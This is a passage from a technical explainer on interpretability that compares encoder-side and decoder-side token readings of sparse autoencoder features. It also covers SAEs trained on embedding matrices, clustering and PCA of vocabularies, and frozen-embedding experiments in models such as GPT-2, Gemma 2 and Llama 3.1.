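The final normalisation appears only on the output side because it sits between the stream and W_U. An SAE usually reads the stream without normalising it, so the dot product is the right measure for the encoder. For SAEs that do normalise their input, the cosine is the better choice. The encoder's bias doesn't change the order of the input list, but it affects whether any single token is enough to make the feature fire.

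The output reading came first. Bloom and Lin (2024), in *Understanding SAE Features with the Logit Lens*, multiplied decoder vectors from layer 8 of GPT-2 small by the unembedding and studied how each vector's scores were distributed over the whole vocabulary. Most distributions looked like a bell curve with a few outliers, which were often related words. Others were skewed, and many of the features behind them raised the scores of a whole class of tokens, such as digits or verbs ending in "-ing". A few had two peaks, which separated tokens by whether they started with a space or a capital letter. Feature 4467 promotes tokens without a leading space, which was hard to tell from its top tokens but obvious from the full distribution.

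Some features make sense only when both sides are known. In *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) describe a feature that fires mainly on text about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two sides suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". They used decoder vectors to list the outputs and example texts to describe the inputs. Liu and Deng report that Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues rejected readings against the embedding matrix because these led to worse descriptions, even in tied models. Liu and Deng kept the encoder reading because in an untied model it finds features that the decoder reading misses.

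### When the two lists agree

In a tied model, ignoring the final gain, the two scores of token t are r_i · e_t and d_i · e_t. The lists have the same order if r_i and d_i point in the same direction. The lists therefore generally agree on every token only if the weights are tied and the encoder and decoder vectors are aligned. In an untied model, even a feature with identical encoder and decoder vectors can have two unrelated lists.

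A feature's encoder and decoder vectors can produce different lists even when they are partly aligned. For example, one feature in the tied toy model has encoder vector (1, −0.5) and decoder vector (1.1, 0.2), which have the same length and a cosine of 0.8.

| | "ice" | "frost" | "the" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder, (1, −0.5) | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Decoder, (1.1, 0.2) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 2.8 | −0.35 |

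The feature responds most to the two cold words but most strongly promotes the token "the". The long vector for "the" exaggerates the difference, as it did in earlier examples.

More generally, scale both vectors to length 1 and let c be their cosine. The encoder vector is then

r = c d + √(1 − c²) n

where n is a unit vector at right angles to d. Each input score is c times the output score plus a second term that the decoder vector says nothing about.

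Liu and Deng measured this cosine for Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs for Gemma 2. In the 9B model, the mean was about 0.8 overall and about 0.55 in early layers. A cosine of 0.8 means that 36% of the encoder vector's squared length lies outside the decoder's direction, and at 0.55 the share is 70%. In Llama Scope, a similar set for Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine was much lower than in Gemma at every depth.

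A rough calculation shows how much the two token lists would overlap at these values. If the scores follow a bell curve and the token vectors spread evenly in all directions, the correlation between the two sets of scores equals the cosine. With Gemma 2's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, the two top-25 lists would then share about five tokens at a cosine of 0.8 and at most one at 0.55. Lists for features with a clear meaning should overlap more, because their top tokens score far above the rest. A token ten standard deviations above the average in the output list would be expected at about 8 in the input list at a cosine of 0.8, and at 5.5 at a cosine of 0.55. The highest of 256,000 random scores would be at about 4.5. The strongest tokens can therefore appear in both lists even in Gemma's early layers, while the weaker ones differ.

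### Where the readable features are

To find out where token lists make sense, Liu and Deng counted how many features at each layer had top tokens that passed three coherence tests, with a separate count for each side. The tests cover spelling, similarity of the token vectors, and how sharply the scores peak.

| Model | Side | Mean share of coherent features | Change with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
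| Gemma 2 2B (tied) | Output | 24.0% | High, low, high |
| | Input | 24.7% | High, low, high |
| Gemma 2 9B (tied) | Output | 25.6% | High, low, high |
| | Input | 25.2% | High, low, high |
| Llama 3.1 8B (untied) | Output | 20.8% | Near zero at first, over 50% at the last layer |
| | Input | 8.9% | Very high at first, negligible after the first third |

The heights can't be compared between rows, because Liu and Deng set the thresholds separately for each model and side, using the median feature of a reference layer. The shapes are more informative, and they changed little when the thresholds were moderately stricter or looser.

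Llama's two curves fall and rise in different parts of the network. They cross near layer 11 of 32, where fewer than 1% of features pass on either side. In Gemma, both the early and the late group appear on each side, as if Llama's two curves had been added together.

Tying offers a simple explanation. An SAE has to reconstruct the residual stream, which in early layers still contains much of the current token's embedding. Some features will therefore have decoder vectors close to the embeddings of the tokens they represent. In a tied model, u_t equals e_t, so such a feature's output list includes those tokens even if its role is to record the token just read. In an untied model, u_t is nearly orthogonal to e_t, so the same kind of feature can have an output list that makes no sense.

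The reverse happens near the output. The stream there contains directions that raise the scores of likely next tokens, and the encoder has to detect those directions. Comparing the encoder with W_E reveals these tokens in a tied model but finds almost nothing in Llama. Even in the tied model, the feature may never fire when one of these tokens is the input.

### Does the feature recognise a token or predict it?

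In an early layer of a tied model, a clear token list doesn't show whether the feature recognises those tokens or predicts them. Making both lists doesn't settle the question, since aligned vectors would give similar lists either way. A researcher has to look at texts in which the feature fires.

The simplest check is to compare the listed tokens with the token on which the feature fires most strongly and with the token that comes next. If the feature fires on the listed tokens, it detects them, and if they tend to come right after the token it fires on, it probably predicts them. A feature can do both.

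Arad and colleagues turned the first half of this check into an input score. For each feature, they took up to 100 texts from Neuronpedia, an online database of SAE features, and found the token in each text that activated the feature most strongly. The input score is the share of these tokens that are in the top 20 of the feature's decoder list. They also calculated an output score, which rises when amplifying the feature makes its listed tokens more likely.

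The two Gemma 2 features whose top tokens are forms of "primary" and "hair" show the difference:

| | "primary", layer 8 | "hair", layer 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Input score | 0.822 | 0 |
| Output score | 0.000005 | 0.808 |

The first feature fires on "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school", as though the previous word were "primary". The second feature's strongest activations in the sampled texts weren't on any of its listed tokens, but amplifying it made the model write about hair.

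The same pattern appeared in samples of 100 features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Features in the first half of the network tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. Features in the last third tended to have the reverse, and those in between scored low on both. Few features scored high on both. The early and late groups that look alike in Gemma's coherence profiles therefore mostly have different roles.

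This input score compares a feature's activating tokens with its output list, which is made from the decoder and the unembedding. That can work in Gemma 2 because the input and output embeddings are tied. In an untied model, a feature that recognises "primary" could score zero because its output list contains unrelated tokens, so the score should use the encoder list instead.

Feature 18206 in GPT-2 small is a less clear-cut case. Bloom and Lin found that it promotes common girls' names and often fires on them too. It fires on the token " Carol", and especially strongly on "ole" in "Carole", which GPT-2 splits into " Car" and "ole". It doesn't fire on "ole" alone, so it also depends on the preceding token. Bloom and Lin suspected that some name tokens carry the feature from the start and that early layers add it when a name is split, but they said the tied embedding made it unclear what was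 happening. These examples show that the feature detects names, but not whether the model uses it to predict another name.

Activation examples can also miss a feature's effect on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had a language model describe features from either activation examples or decoder lists, then tested how well the descriptions matched the features' inputs and outputs. In the output test, a judge model was given three sets of text and had to pick the one produced by amplifying the described feature, so chance was one in three. On residual-stream features of Gemma 2 2B, the judge succeeded 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on examples and 56.5% with those based on decoder lists. In general, examples were better for describing inputs and decoder lists for describing outputs, while combining them usually worked best for both.

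### Coherent lists can still be wrong

A list can be perfectly coherent and still fail to name the tokens that activate a feature. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, tested this directly in four small models, all with tied embeddings. They made lists of 25 tokens and measured two things: the share of the most strongly activating tokens that appeared in the list, and the share of the 25 tokens most promoted by amplifying the feature. In GPT-2 small the results were:

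| List | Activating tokens found | Promoted tokens found |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, plain | 7.8% | 4.3% |
| Decoder, plain | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| Encoder, corrected | 39.3% | 2.0% |
| Decoder, corrected | 26.4% | 15.2% |

The plain encoder list was worse than the plain decoder list even at finding the tokens that activate the feature. Part of the reason may be that GPT-2 small represents token identity in a new form after its first feed-forward block, so later encoders don't need to read along the original embeddings. That doesn't explain why the decoder list did better. One possible explanation is that the encoder vectors of similar features tilt away from each other, as Bricken and colleagues found, which could add directions unrelated to the feature's tokens. In the other three models, plain encoder lists found only 0.7% to 1.9% of activating tokens.

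For the output side, Lee and colleagues correct d_i much as the Jacobian lens does. For the input side, they work backwards from r_i to find the change to the starting vector that would most increase the feature's activation. They then look for the token whose embedding would produce that change if it replaced the current token x. They score each candidate t by the dot product of the desired change with e_t − e_x, scaled to length 1.

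With the correction, the encoder list contained five times as many activating tokens in GPT-2 small and fewer than half as many promoted tokens. Researchers can therefore use token lists to separate the two roles even when the embeddings are tied, but they need information about the layers in between, which comes from running the model on sample text. It is uncertain how much of the input-side gain comes from the layers, because the corrected method also replaces the raw embeddings with scaled differences between embeddings.

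The test counts only exact token matches, so the low percentages don't mean that most features are meaningless. A feature that responds to legal writing, for example, may fire on hundreds of tokens, far more than a list of 25 could cover.

How well the plain decoder list works also depends on the layer. In Gemma 3 1B, it included 1.0% of the promoted tokens at layer 7, 3.8% at layer 13, 15.4% at layer 17 and 18.3% at layer 22 of 26. At layer 22, the corrected list included slightly fewer, at 15.6%. The correction is therefore most useful far from the output, where the plain list is least likely to describe what the feature promotes.

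In Gemma 3, plain decoder lists found only about 1% to 2% of activating tokens in the main test, which seems to conflict with the high early input scores in Gemma 2. The choice of layers may explain this. Lee and colleagues sampled four layers per Gemma 3 model. If the four in the 1B model were the same as in the depth analysis, the test skipped roughly the first quarter of the network, where token-recognising features should be most common.

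### Is tying the cause?

Liu and Deng attribute the difference between Gemma's and Llama's depth profiles to tying. The arithmetic makes this plausible, but the comparison covers only two model families, which also differ in other ways:

- **SAE recipe.** Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that Gemma Scope uses JumpReLU, which sets activations below a learned threshold to zero, while Llama Scope uses a TopK function, which keeps only a fixed number of the largest activations.
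- **Dictionary size.** The SAEs have 16,384 features for Gemma 2 9B and 32,768 for Llama 3.1 8B.
- **The language models.** They have different training data, vocabularies and architectures. For example, Gemma multiplies its token vectors by √d at the input, which could affect how strongly the early stream reflects the current token.

Dictionary size is unlikely to explain the pattern by itself. A larger dictionary may split one concept among several features and lower the share that pass a test, but both of Llama's curves come from the same dictionary. To explain the pattern alone, dictionary size would have to reduce coherent output lists but not coherent input lists in early layers, and do the reverse in late layers.

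The thresholds are also unlikely to be the cause. Liu and Deng set the input thresholds at an early layer in all three models, yet the share of coherent input lists rises again in Gemma's late layers and not in Llama's.

The SAE recipe is harder to rule out because it may affect how well encoder and decoder vectors align. Llama's vectors are less aligned than Gemma's. If an early encoder vector points towards a group of token embeddings but its decoder vector doesn't, the two lists will differ whether or not the model is tied. Results from GPT-2 small provide some evidence that TopK alone isn't responsible. The SAEs Lee and colleagues used for it are also TopK, yet their plain decoder lists included almost as large a share of the activating tokens as of the promoted ones.

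Swapping the matrices would test the alignment explanation on the existing Llama SAEs. If comparing early decoder vectors with W_E gives coherent lists, those vectors represent input tokens, and comparing them with the untied unembedding fails to show it. If the lists remain incoherent, poor alignment between encoder and decoder is at least part of the explanation. Comparing late encoder vectors with W_U would be the equivalent test for late layers. Liu and Deng report neither comparison.

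Swapping the matrices still wouldn't remove the differences between the language models. Isolating the effect of tying requires a tied and an untied model with the same architecture, training data and vocabulary, and SAEs trained on both with the same recipe, dictionary size and text. Batley and Saha's tied and untied models, which were trained on the same text, would be a reasonable starting point. Training each SAE more than once would show how much the profiles vary by chance. If tying is the cause, both curves should be U-shaped in the tied model, while in the untied model the input curve should fall and the output curve should rise. Similar profiles in both models would suggest that the cause is the SAEs or some other difference between Gemma and Llama.

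## Training a sparse autoencoder on the embedding matrix to group tokens

So far, the token lists have come from directions found in a layer's weights, through fine-tuning, or with an SAE trained on running text. A researcher can also look for directions by training an SAE on the rows of the embedding matrix, which doesn't require running the language model. Each feature of such an embedding SAE is active on certain tokens, so the features sort the vocabulary into groups.

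### From rows to groups

The procedure has five steps:

1. Select rows of W_E. Many tokens are word fragments or markers, so a researcher may keep only whole words. *Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry* (2026) did this for GPT-2 and kept 30,932 of the 50,257 tokens.
2. Subtract the average row from each row, so that the features don't have to represent what all tokens share. Scaling the rows to length 1 is optional. Without it, tokens with long vectors count for more in the reconstruction error.
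3. Choose the dictionary size and the sparsity.
4. Train the SAE, passing over the same rows many times.
5. Run each row through the encoder. A token belongs to a feature's group if the feature's activation is above zero, or above some small threshold. The size of the activation gives the token's rank in the group.

The third step largely determines the size of the groups. With N tokens, m features and k active features per token, the average group has Nk/m tokens. For 30,000 tokens, 2,000 features and six active features per token, the average is 90 tokens per group.

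A researcher can choose the settings by training two SAEs and measuring how closely their features match. For each feature in one SAE, the researcher finds the decoder vector in the other with the highest cosine similarity, then averages these similarities. *Successor Heads* (2023) used this measure for an SAE trained on the vectors that tokens have after a model's first feed-forward block, and chose 512 features, a sparsity penalty of 0.3 and 100 passes over the data. A close match between two SAEs makes it less likely that a group of tokens is an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show that the group means anything.

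The encoder's activations can also leave gaps in a group. An SAE with a general feature for colours and a separate one for "red" may activate only the separate one on "red", so the colour group lacks an obvious member. This is called absorption. In a comment on LessWrong, Michael Pearce suggests a check for SAEs in general. He treats the encoder vector as giving a feature's "specific" meaning and the decoder vector as giving its "broad" meaning, and compares the top activations for both. For the embedding matrix, this means also ranking the token rows by their dot product with the decoder vector. If "red" ranks high there but is missing from the encoder's group, another feature has probably absorbed it. Pearce warns that the decoder's list may mix meanings, especially among its weaker entries.

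Embedding SAEs are different from SAEs trained on sentence embeddings. *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained an SAE on vectors that a model computes for whole sentences, so its features group texts rather than vocabulary items. These sentence vectors are not rows of W_E, and W_U may not turn them into meaningful token scores.

### Why "deaf" can belong to two groups

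Suppose three tokens have these vectors after centring, and an SAE has learned one feature along each axis:

| | Sound | Disability | Third axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| "deaf" | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| "loud" | 0.9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| "blind" | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If the SAE keeps every value above 0.2 and sets the rest to zero, the sound group contains "deaf" and "loud", and the disability group contains "deaf" and "blind". The groups overlap because "deaf" has a large value on both axes.

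Ordinary clustering can't give this result. K-means, for example, assigns each token to the nearest of k cluster centres. With two clusters, the best solution puts "deaf" with "loud" and leaves "blind" on its own. "Deaf" is only slightly closer to "loud" (a distance of 0.71) than to "blind" (0.73), but the clusters don't show any link between "deaf" and "blind". K-means is in effect an extreme form of sparse coding in which every token has exactly one active feature, with a strength of 1. An SAE allows several features with different strengths, so it can represent "deaf" as 0.8 of sound plus 0.7 of disability.

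The hard cut-off turns "deaf" into (0.8, 0.7, 0). This loses 0.01 of the original vector's squared length of 1.14, so about 0.9% is unexplained.

An SAE trained with a penalty on its activations does worse. Take one coordinate with value a and a feature activation z. The loss for this coordinate is

(a − z)² + λz

which is smallest at z = a − λ/2, or at zero if that would be negative. With λ = 0.4, training therefore subtracts 0.2 from every active value. The groups stay the same, but "deaf" becomes (0.6, 0.5, 0) and the unexplained share rises to 7.9%. The cosine between "deaf" and its reconstruction hardly changes, going from 0.996 to 0.995.

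The two measures differ because the cosine ignores length. If the reconstruction has s times the length of the original and a cosine of c with it, the unexplained share is

1 − 2sc + s²

Shrinking every activation lowers s much more than c. An SAE can therefore assign tokens to sensible groups even when its reconstruction error is high. A researcher can remove the shrinkage by keeping the features the SAE selected and refitting their activations without the sparsity penalty.

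### Shrinkage and missing features

A researcher can use cosine similarity and unexplained variance together to estimate how much of an SAE's error comes from shrinkage. For example, an embedding SAE with 2,000 features might use about six of them per token and produce reconstructions that have a cosine of 0.7 with the original vectors and leave 60% of the variance unexplained.

Shrinkage accounts for only a small part of this error. With a cosine of 0.7, the best possible length for the reconstruction is 0.7 times the original. That would still leave 1 − 0.7², or 51%, unexplained, so correcting the lengths would recover at most about nine of the 60 percentage points. The rest of the error lies in directions that the six active features don't cover. This estimate treats the averages as if they described a single typical token and assumes that both measures use centred vectors.

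Explaining 40% of the variance with six features would still be far better than chance. The best six of 2,000 random feature directions would explain only about 7% of a random 768-dimensional vector. But the six features would describe less than half of what distinguishes a token from the average token, so two tokens with the same active features could have quite different embeddings.

### "Season" and "physics" in GPT-2

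In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) split real token embeddings into sparse features with a method related to SAEs. The idea is older than SAEs, and they trace it to work on word vectors by Faruqui and colleagues (2015) and Arora and colleagues (2018).

Their method has no encoder. For each token, it finds the dictionary direction with the largest dot product with the token's embedding and records that dot product minus λ/2 as the coefficient. It then subtracts the direction times this coefficient from the embedding and repeats the search on the remainder, stopping when the next coefficient would be zero or negative. After coding all the tokens, it updates the dictionary by gradient descent and codes them again. The codes can be more accurate than an SAE's, because an SAE chooses all its active features in a single step.

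Deng and colleagues centred the embeddings and used a dictionary eight times as large as the embedding dimension. For GPT-2, they picked two tokens with clear meanings, took the three strongest features of each, and listed the 20 tokens on which each feature was most active:

| Token | Feature | Examples from the list |
|---|---|---|
| "season" | Television and radio | "episode", "podcast", "flashbacks" |
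| | Seasons of the year | "winter", "summer", "autumn" |
| | Lengths of time | "year", "decade", "month" |
| "physics" | Physical sciences | "math", "chemistry", "particle" |
| | Fields of study | "biology", "economics", "theology" |
| | Astronomy | "galaxies", "asteroid", "planetary" |

The tokens closest to "season" in the embedding matrix are much more mixed. They include "summer", "episode", "playoff" and "podcast", along with junk from web text such as "StreamerBot". The sparse features separate the sense related to "summer" from the one related to "episode". But none of the three features is about sports, even though "preseason", "postseason" and "playoff" are all close neighbours of "season".

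The lists also include tokens that differ only in case or spaces. Without these differences, the 20 tokens in the television and radio list would be only 11 strings, some of which are fragments such as "isode" and "odcast".

The decomposition explained more than 90% of the variance in every model Deng and colleagues tested, so together the features account for most of the differences between tokens.

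### Grammatical number

Few studies train SAEs on the embedding matrix. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) is a recent exception that studies how models choose between forms such as "is" and "are". Solinsky and Pakhomov developed their approach on Pythia 70M, then trained embedding SAEs with 16,384 features for Gemma 2 2B and 32,768 for Llama 3.1 8B. These are Matryoshka SAEs, which have to reconstruct their input with small parts of the dictionary as well as with all of it. This encourages the features in the smallest part to be general.

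One embedding feature responds to plural nouns for people, such as "children", though it at first looked like a marker for plural nouns in general. A reader who saw only a list of its top tokens could have given it either label.

Solinsky and Pakhomov do not rely on such lists alone. To find features for grammatical number, they collected 1,700 nouns whose singular and plural forms are both single tokens, and compared each feature's activations on the two sets. Their measure, Cliff's delta, is 1 if every plural noun activates the feature more strongly than every singular noun, −1 if the reverse is true, and in between if the two ranges overlap. The same approach works for any property with known examples on both sides. It can also find a feature whose top 20 tokens would have suggested a narrower meaning.

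An embedding SAE can only find information that is stored for a token before any context is available. Grammatical number is an example. "Man" is almost always singular, so its row can store that fact, but "deer" can be singular or plural, and the model has to infer which from a context such as "one deer".

### Clusters and principal components

Clustering is simpler than training an SAE and often gives readable groups too. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) applied k-means to the output embeddings of OLMoE-1B-7B, an open language model, and most of the clusters grouped tokens related by meaning or grammar. With 50 clusters, one consisted of three-digit numbers. With 1,000, one covered economic terms, and with 5,000, one covered bees ("bee", "Honey", "hone").

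The number of clusters determines how fine the groups are, and each token belongs to only one group, so "honey" can't be in both a group for bees and a group for food. An SAE, by contrast, can in principle have both a broad and a narrow feature active on the same token.

*Detecting LLM Hallucinations via Embedding Cluster Geometry*, which sorted its tokens into 40 clusters, cites earlier findings that clustering often puts antonyms together. It explains that "hot" and "cold" both concern temperature but lie at opposite ends of a line within that subject. An SAE could represent this with one feature for temperature and a separate feature for each end, but the training objective contains nothing about opposites, so whether it does depends on training.

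Principal component analysis (PCA) finds directions instead of clusters. The first component is the line along which the tokens vary most, the second is the line of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Applied to "deaf", "loud" and "blind" alone, it gives these values:

| | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| "deaf" | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| "loud" | 0.60 | −0.13 |
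| "blind" | −0.61 | −0.13 |

The first component accounts for 88% of the variance. It contrasts sound with disability rather than representing either one, with "loud" at one end and "blind" at the other. "Deaf" involves both, so the two contributions cancel and its value is close to zero. A list of the component's top and bottom tokens would therefore omit "deaf".

PCA produces at most as many components as the vectors have dimensions (768 in GPT-2 small), and nearly every token has a nonzero value on every component. An SAE can have several thousand features, with only a few active on each token. But PCA needs no training or choice of dictionary size, and it gives the same components each time, apart from their signs.

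Principal component analysis is most useful for finding broad divisions of the vocabulary. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) scored the coherence of the top 30 singular vectors in three models' vocabulary spaces. (Singular vectors are the same as principal components if the rows have been centred first.) The leading vectors were much more coherent than the later ones. The most coherent vector in Gemma 2 2B grouped old English spellings and scored 0.88, compared with an average of 0.39 over the 30 vectors. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it grouped characters from the Korean alphabet and scored 0.64, compared with an average of 0.25. The leading components may be enough to find a writing system, but finer distinctions, such as the senses of "season", need a sparse method.

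### Too few rows

An embedding SAE has very little data to learn from. Bricken and colleagues trained their SAE on 8 billion activation vectors, about 160,000 times the number of rows in GPT-2's embedding matrix. Researchers can't collect more rows because the vocabulary is fixed.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) for the embedding matrix is trained on every token it will ever be used on, so the usual risk of a small dataset, that the result won't carry over to new data, doesn't apply. But with enough features, the SAE can reach a low error by memorising the rows without finding anything they share.

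The extreme case is one feature per token, with the token's own vector (scaled to length 1) as the decoder vector. The reconstruction is perfect and only one feature is active at a time, yet every group has a single member. The usual training loss even favours this solution. If a token's vector x is a sum of unit-length decoder vectors with strengths z_i, the triangle inequality gives

Σ z_i ≥ ‖x‖

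so no exact reconstruction can have a penalty below λ‖x‖. A single feature pointing straight at the token reaches this minimum. Describing "deaf" as 0.8 of sound, 0.7 of disability and 0.1 of the third axis costs 1.6λ, while a feature just for "deaf" costs only 1.07λ.

The main way to keep an SAE from giving each token its own feature is to make the dictionary much smaller than the set of tokens. The SAE that Solinsky and Pakhomov trained on Gemma 2 2B has about 16 tokens per feature. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, the ratio is about four. That may not be enough to force different words to share a feature, since the spelling variants of one common word could fill a group. Merging these variants and counting the distinct words left in each group shows whether the features group different words or only different spellings.

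Training changes the rows of rare tokens more slowly, so they keep more of their random starting values. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) found that meaning and grammar shape the embeddings early, while later training mainly refines the relations between forms of rare words. Groups of rare tokens are therefore likely to be less reliable, particularly in a model trained only briefly.

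An SAE that weights all rows equally gives a rare token as much influence as " the", so it can use many features for scraps of web text that almost never appear in the language model's input or output. Weighting each row by the token's frequency would reduce this, but a few very common words would then dominate the loss. Training only on whole words is a compromise, but it leaves out word fragments that may belong to meaningful groups.

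Even a coherent group with many tokens partly reflects how the model was trained. In a tied model, training shapes the embedding matrix more for output than for input, so the groups should mostly contain tokens that the model predicts in similar contexts.

### Does the matrix contain a sparse dictionary?

An SAE will describe any set of vectors as sums of a few features, whether or not the model uses them. Jake Mendel asks on LessWrong whether a sparse dictionary exists in the embedding matrix.

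The embedding matrix is an attractive place to study superposition because all of its vectors are known. However, it doesn't fit the usual account well. In that account, a layer computes features and then packs them into a space with too few dimensions, but no layer comes before the embedding. The rows already form one sparse dictionary, in which every token uses a single entry. Mendel finds this dictionary unsatisfactory because the model clearly learns something about how tokens relate, which the dictionary doesn't capture.

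He notes that SAEs trained on the embedding do quite well, but considers the task much easier than in other layers because the dataset is "deceptively small". If the error were exactly zero, he would accept that the dictionary is real, though perhaps incomplete. That conclusion also requires the dictionary to be much smaller than the vocabulary, since one feature per token would also give zero error. A small remaining error could be noise from training, while a large one would suggest that the rows contain some other kind of structure.

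Mendel's first proposed test is basis pursuit. For a given dictionary D, this method solves a separate optimisation problem for each token x:

minimise Σ|z_i| subject to Dz = x

Solving directly for each token's sparse code z avoids relying on an SAE's encoder, which may choose the wrong features even if the dictionary D is right. The embedding matrix has few enough rows to make the extra computation practical. The strict form of the problem requires Dz to equal the token's embedding x exactly. A dictionary that spans the whole space can always meet this requirement, so the useful measure is the number of active features. Measuring how small the error gets, as Mendel wants to, requires a version that allows some error in exchange for sparser codes.

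He would repeat the test on checkpoints from the language model's training. If the error shrinks towards zero, the model may be removing noise around a sparse dictionary. If it levels off above zero, whatever the dictionary misses probably has a function in the model.

Deng and colleagues provide partial evidence for a sparse dictionary. They estimated how many features an average token needs, using a measure that was accurate up to about 20 features on artificial data where the true number was known. Token embeddings from BERT, TinyStories, GPT-Neo and GPT-2 models all needed far fewer features than random vectors from a standard Gaussian distribution. However, Gaussian vectors vary equally in all directions and real embeddings don't, which could by itself make real embeddings easier to describe with few features. Deng and colleagues also tested only finished models, so their results don't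 establish whether the error shrinks during training.

A sparse dictionary describes circles badly, and Mendel asks whether circles are common in the embedding. Suppose the four seasons lie at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Ignoring biases, an SAE that can use only one feature per token needs four features to reconstruct them exactly, one per season, because activations can't be negative. This is perfectly sparse, but it puts each season in its own group and doesn't show that the seasons form a cycle. PCA would find the plane of the circle with two components.

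### Freezing the embedding

Mendel's second test would measure how much the learned embedding matters. He would give GPT-2 random token vectors, rejecting any that are too similar to each other, and train the model from scratch while keeping these vectors fixed. He also suggests replacing one row of the embedding matrix at a time in the trained model, then fine-tuning. If random embeddings make the model much worse and basis pursuit leaves an error that doesn't tend to zero, he would conclude that the matrix contains important structure that superposition doesn't explain.

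Bochkov (2026), in *Do Language Models Need a Trainable Input Embedding Table?*, ran a similar test on models with about 1.7 billion parameters. He wrote each of 49,152 token numbers as a 16-digit binary code and repeated the code 128 times to fill an input vector of 2,048 numbers. These vectors stayed fixed throughout training. One variant scrambled the codes, one added a layer to make up for most of the missing parameters, and one scaled the vectors to a typical starting length. The table shows accuracy in per cent after training on 100 billion tokens:

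| Input vectors | HellaSwag | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 57.79 | 72.69 | 47.72 |
| Fixed codes | 52.40 | 70.51 | 42.75 |
| Fixed, scrambled | 51.44 | 71.16 | 42.29 |
| Fixed, extra layer | 52.85 | 70.46 | 42.85 |
| Fixed, scaled | 53.34 | 71.49 | 44.52 |

HellaSwag and PIQA are multiple-choice tests on which guessing would score 25% and 50%, respectively. LAMBADA tests prediction of the last word of a passage. The learned embedding improved scores on all three, but the models clearly worked without one. Scaling alone closed more than a third of the gap on LAMBADA, so a test with random vectors has to use vectors of suitable length, or it will partly measure the effect of badly scaled input.

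Each of these results comes from a single training run. In a smaller study with three runs per design, the fixed codes did slightly better than the learned embedding, with a perplexity of 2.36 against 2.44, but this difference is smaller than the spread between runs of the same design.

The layers can evidently build most of what they need from vectors with no learned meaning. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) did roughly the opposite and kept the layers random and frozen. A comment in Mendel's thread mentions a paper of this kind in which training only the embeddings was enough to do fairly well on some algorithmic tasks. Learned structure in either the embeddings or the layers can partly make up for its absence in the other, so it is hard to infer from performance alone how much an ordinary embedding contains.

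Bochkov's result also doesn't show what would happen if GPT-2's embedding matrix were frozen, because his models had a separate, trainable output matrix. GPT-2 has tied embeddings, so freezing its matrix would also fix the vectors that score the next token. If those vectors were random, "ice" and "frost" would no longer be close together, and the model would have to raise their scores separately. Any loss of performance could then come from the output side and reveal little about the input. Testing the input alone would require untying GPT-2's embeddings, freezing only the input matrix, and comparing the model with an untied GPT-2 that learns both matrices.

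## Token features in autoencoders trained on the residual stream

Many features of an SAE trained on running text respond to one token or a small group of tokens, much like those of an embedding SAE, even though the training text contains each token in many contexts. This is partly because the language model's internal vectors stay close to what the current token alone would produce, and partly because of how SAEs are trained.

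### Why the stream leads to token features

Dooms and Wilhelm (2025), in *Tokenized SAEs*, measured how much of a vector the current token accounts for. They took the vector at the final position of about 38,000 prompts, each 128 tokens long. They also ran each vocabulary token preceded only by the marker that opens a text, and took its vector at the same layer. In more than 20% of prompts, the full prompt's vector was closest to the one produced by running its last token, or a spelling variant of it, this way. This held at every layer of every model they tested, including Gemma 2B, which has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens. In GPT-2 small, the last three tokens were generally enough to approximate the full prompt's vector.

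These lone-token vectors differ from the rows of the embedding matrix. By layer 8 of GPT-2 small, eight layers have added to the token's embedding, so a token feature there may point in a different direction from the embedding.

Token frequency also matters, because an SAE minimises its average error over all positions in the training text. Suppose tokens a and b have vectors x_a and x_b and make up fractions f_a and f_b of the text. If they share one feature at a fixed strength, the best shared vector is their frequency-weighted average, and sharing adds this much error:

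f_a f_b / (f_a + f_b) × ‖x_a − x_b‖²

Sharing a feature between two tokens adds little error if either token is rare or their vectors are close. In the toy vocabulary, a feature shared by "ice" and "dog" would add about 145 times as much error as one shared by "ice" and "frost", if "dog" and "frost" were equally common. An SAE with a limited dictionary should therefore have separate features for common tokens and shared features for rarer, similar ones, which is the pattern Dooms and Wilhelm found.

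A group's boundaries thus depend on the SAE's training text and dictionary size as well as the language model. When Dooms and Wilhelm compared SAEs of different sizes for the same GPT-2 layer, each feature in the larger ones responded to fewer tokens.

### Lone tokens in a GPT-2 autoencoder

Dooms and Wilhelm studied Joseph Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, which *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) calls the de facto reference release for that model. Each SAE has 24,576 features. At layer 8, 76% of the features fired on at least one token presented on its own.

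A feature can fire on a lone token without mainly representing it, so Dooms and Wilhelm checked whether the lone tokens predicted what activates the feature in longer text. Among features that fire on a lone token, the strongest lone token was a correct prediction for 39% (about 30% of all features), and at least one lone token was correct for 66% (about 50% of all features). They estimate that 35% to 45% of features mainly reconstruct common tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs of tokens.

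They also labelled the first 21 features at layer 8 by hand. Nine responded to a single token or word, such as "Pier", "told" or "recipe". Another five responded to groups of tokens or words, though one of these features also depended on context. One group contained "weeks", "months" and "years", and another contained "solved", "addressed" and "resolved". A third consisted of "Anglo", "Alred" and "Pf", which have no obvious meaning in common.

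### A lookup table for the current token

To free the dictionary from this work, Dooms and Wilhelm gave the SAE a table T with one vector per vocabulary token. For current token t, the reconstruction becomes

x̂ = z W_dec + b_dec + T_t

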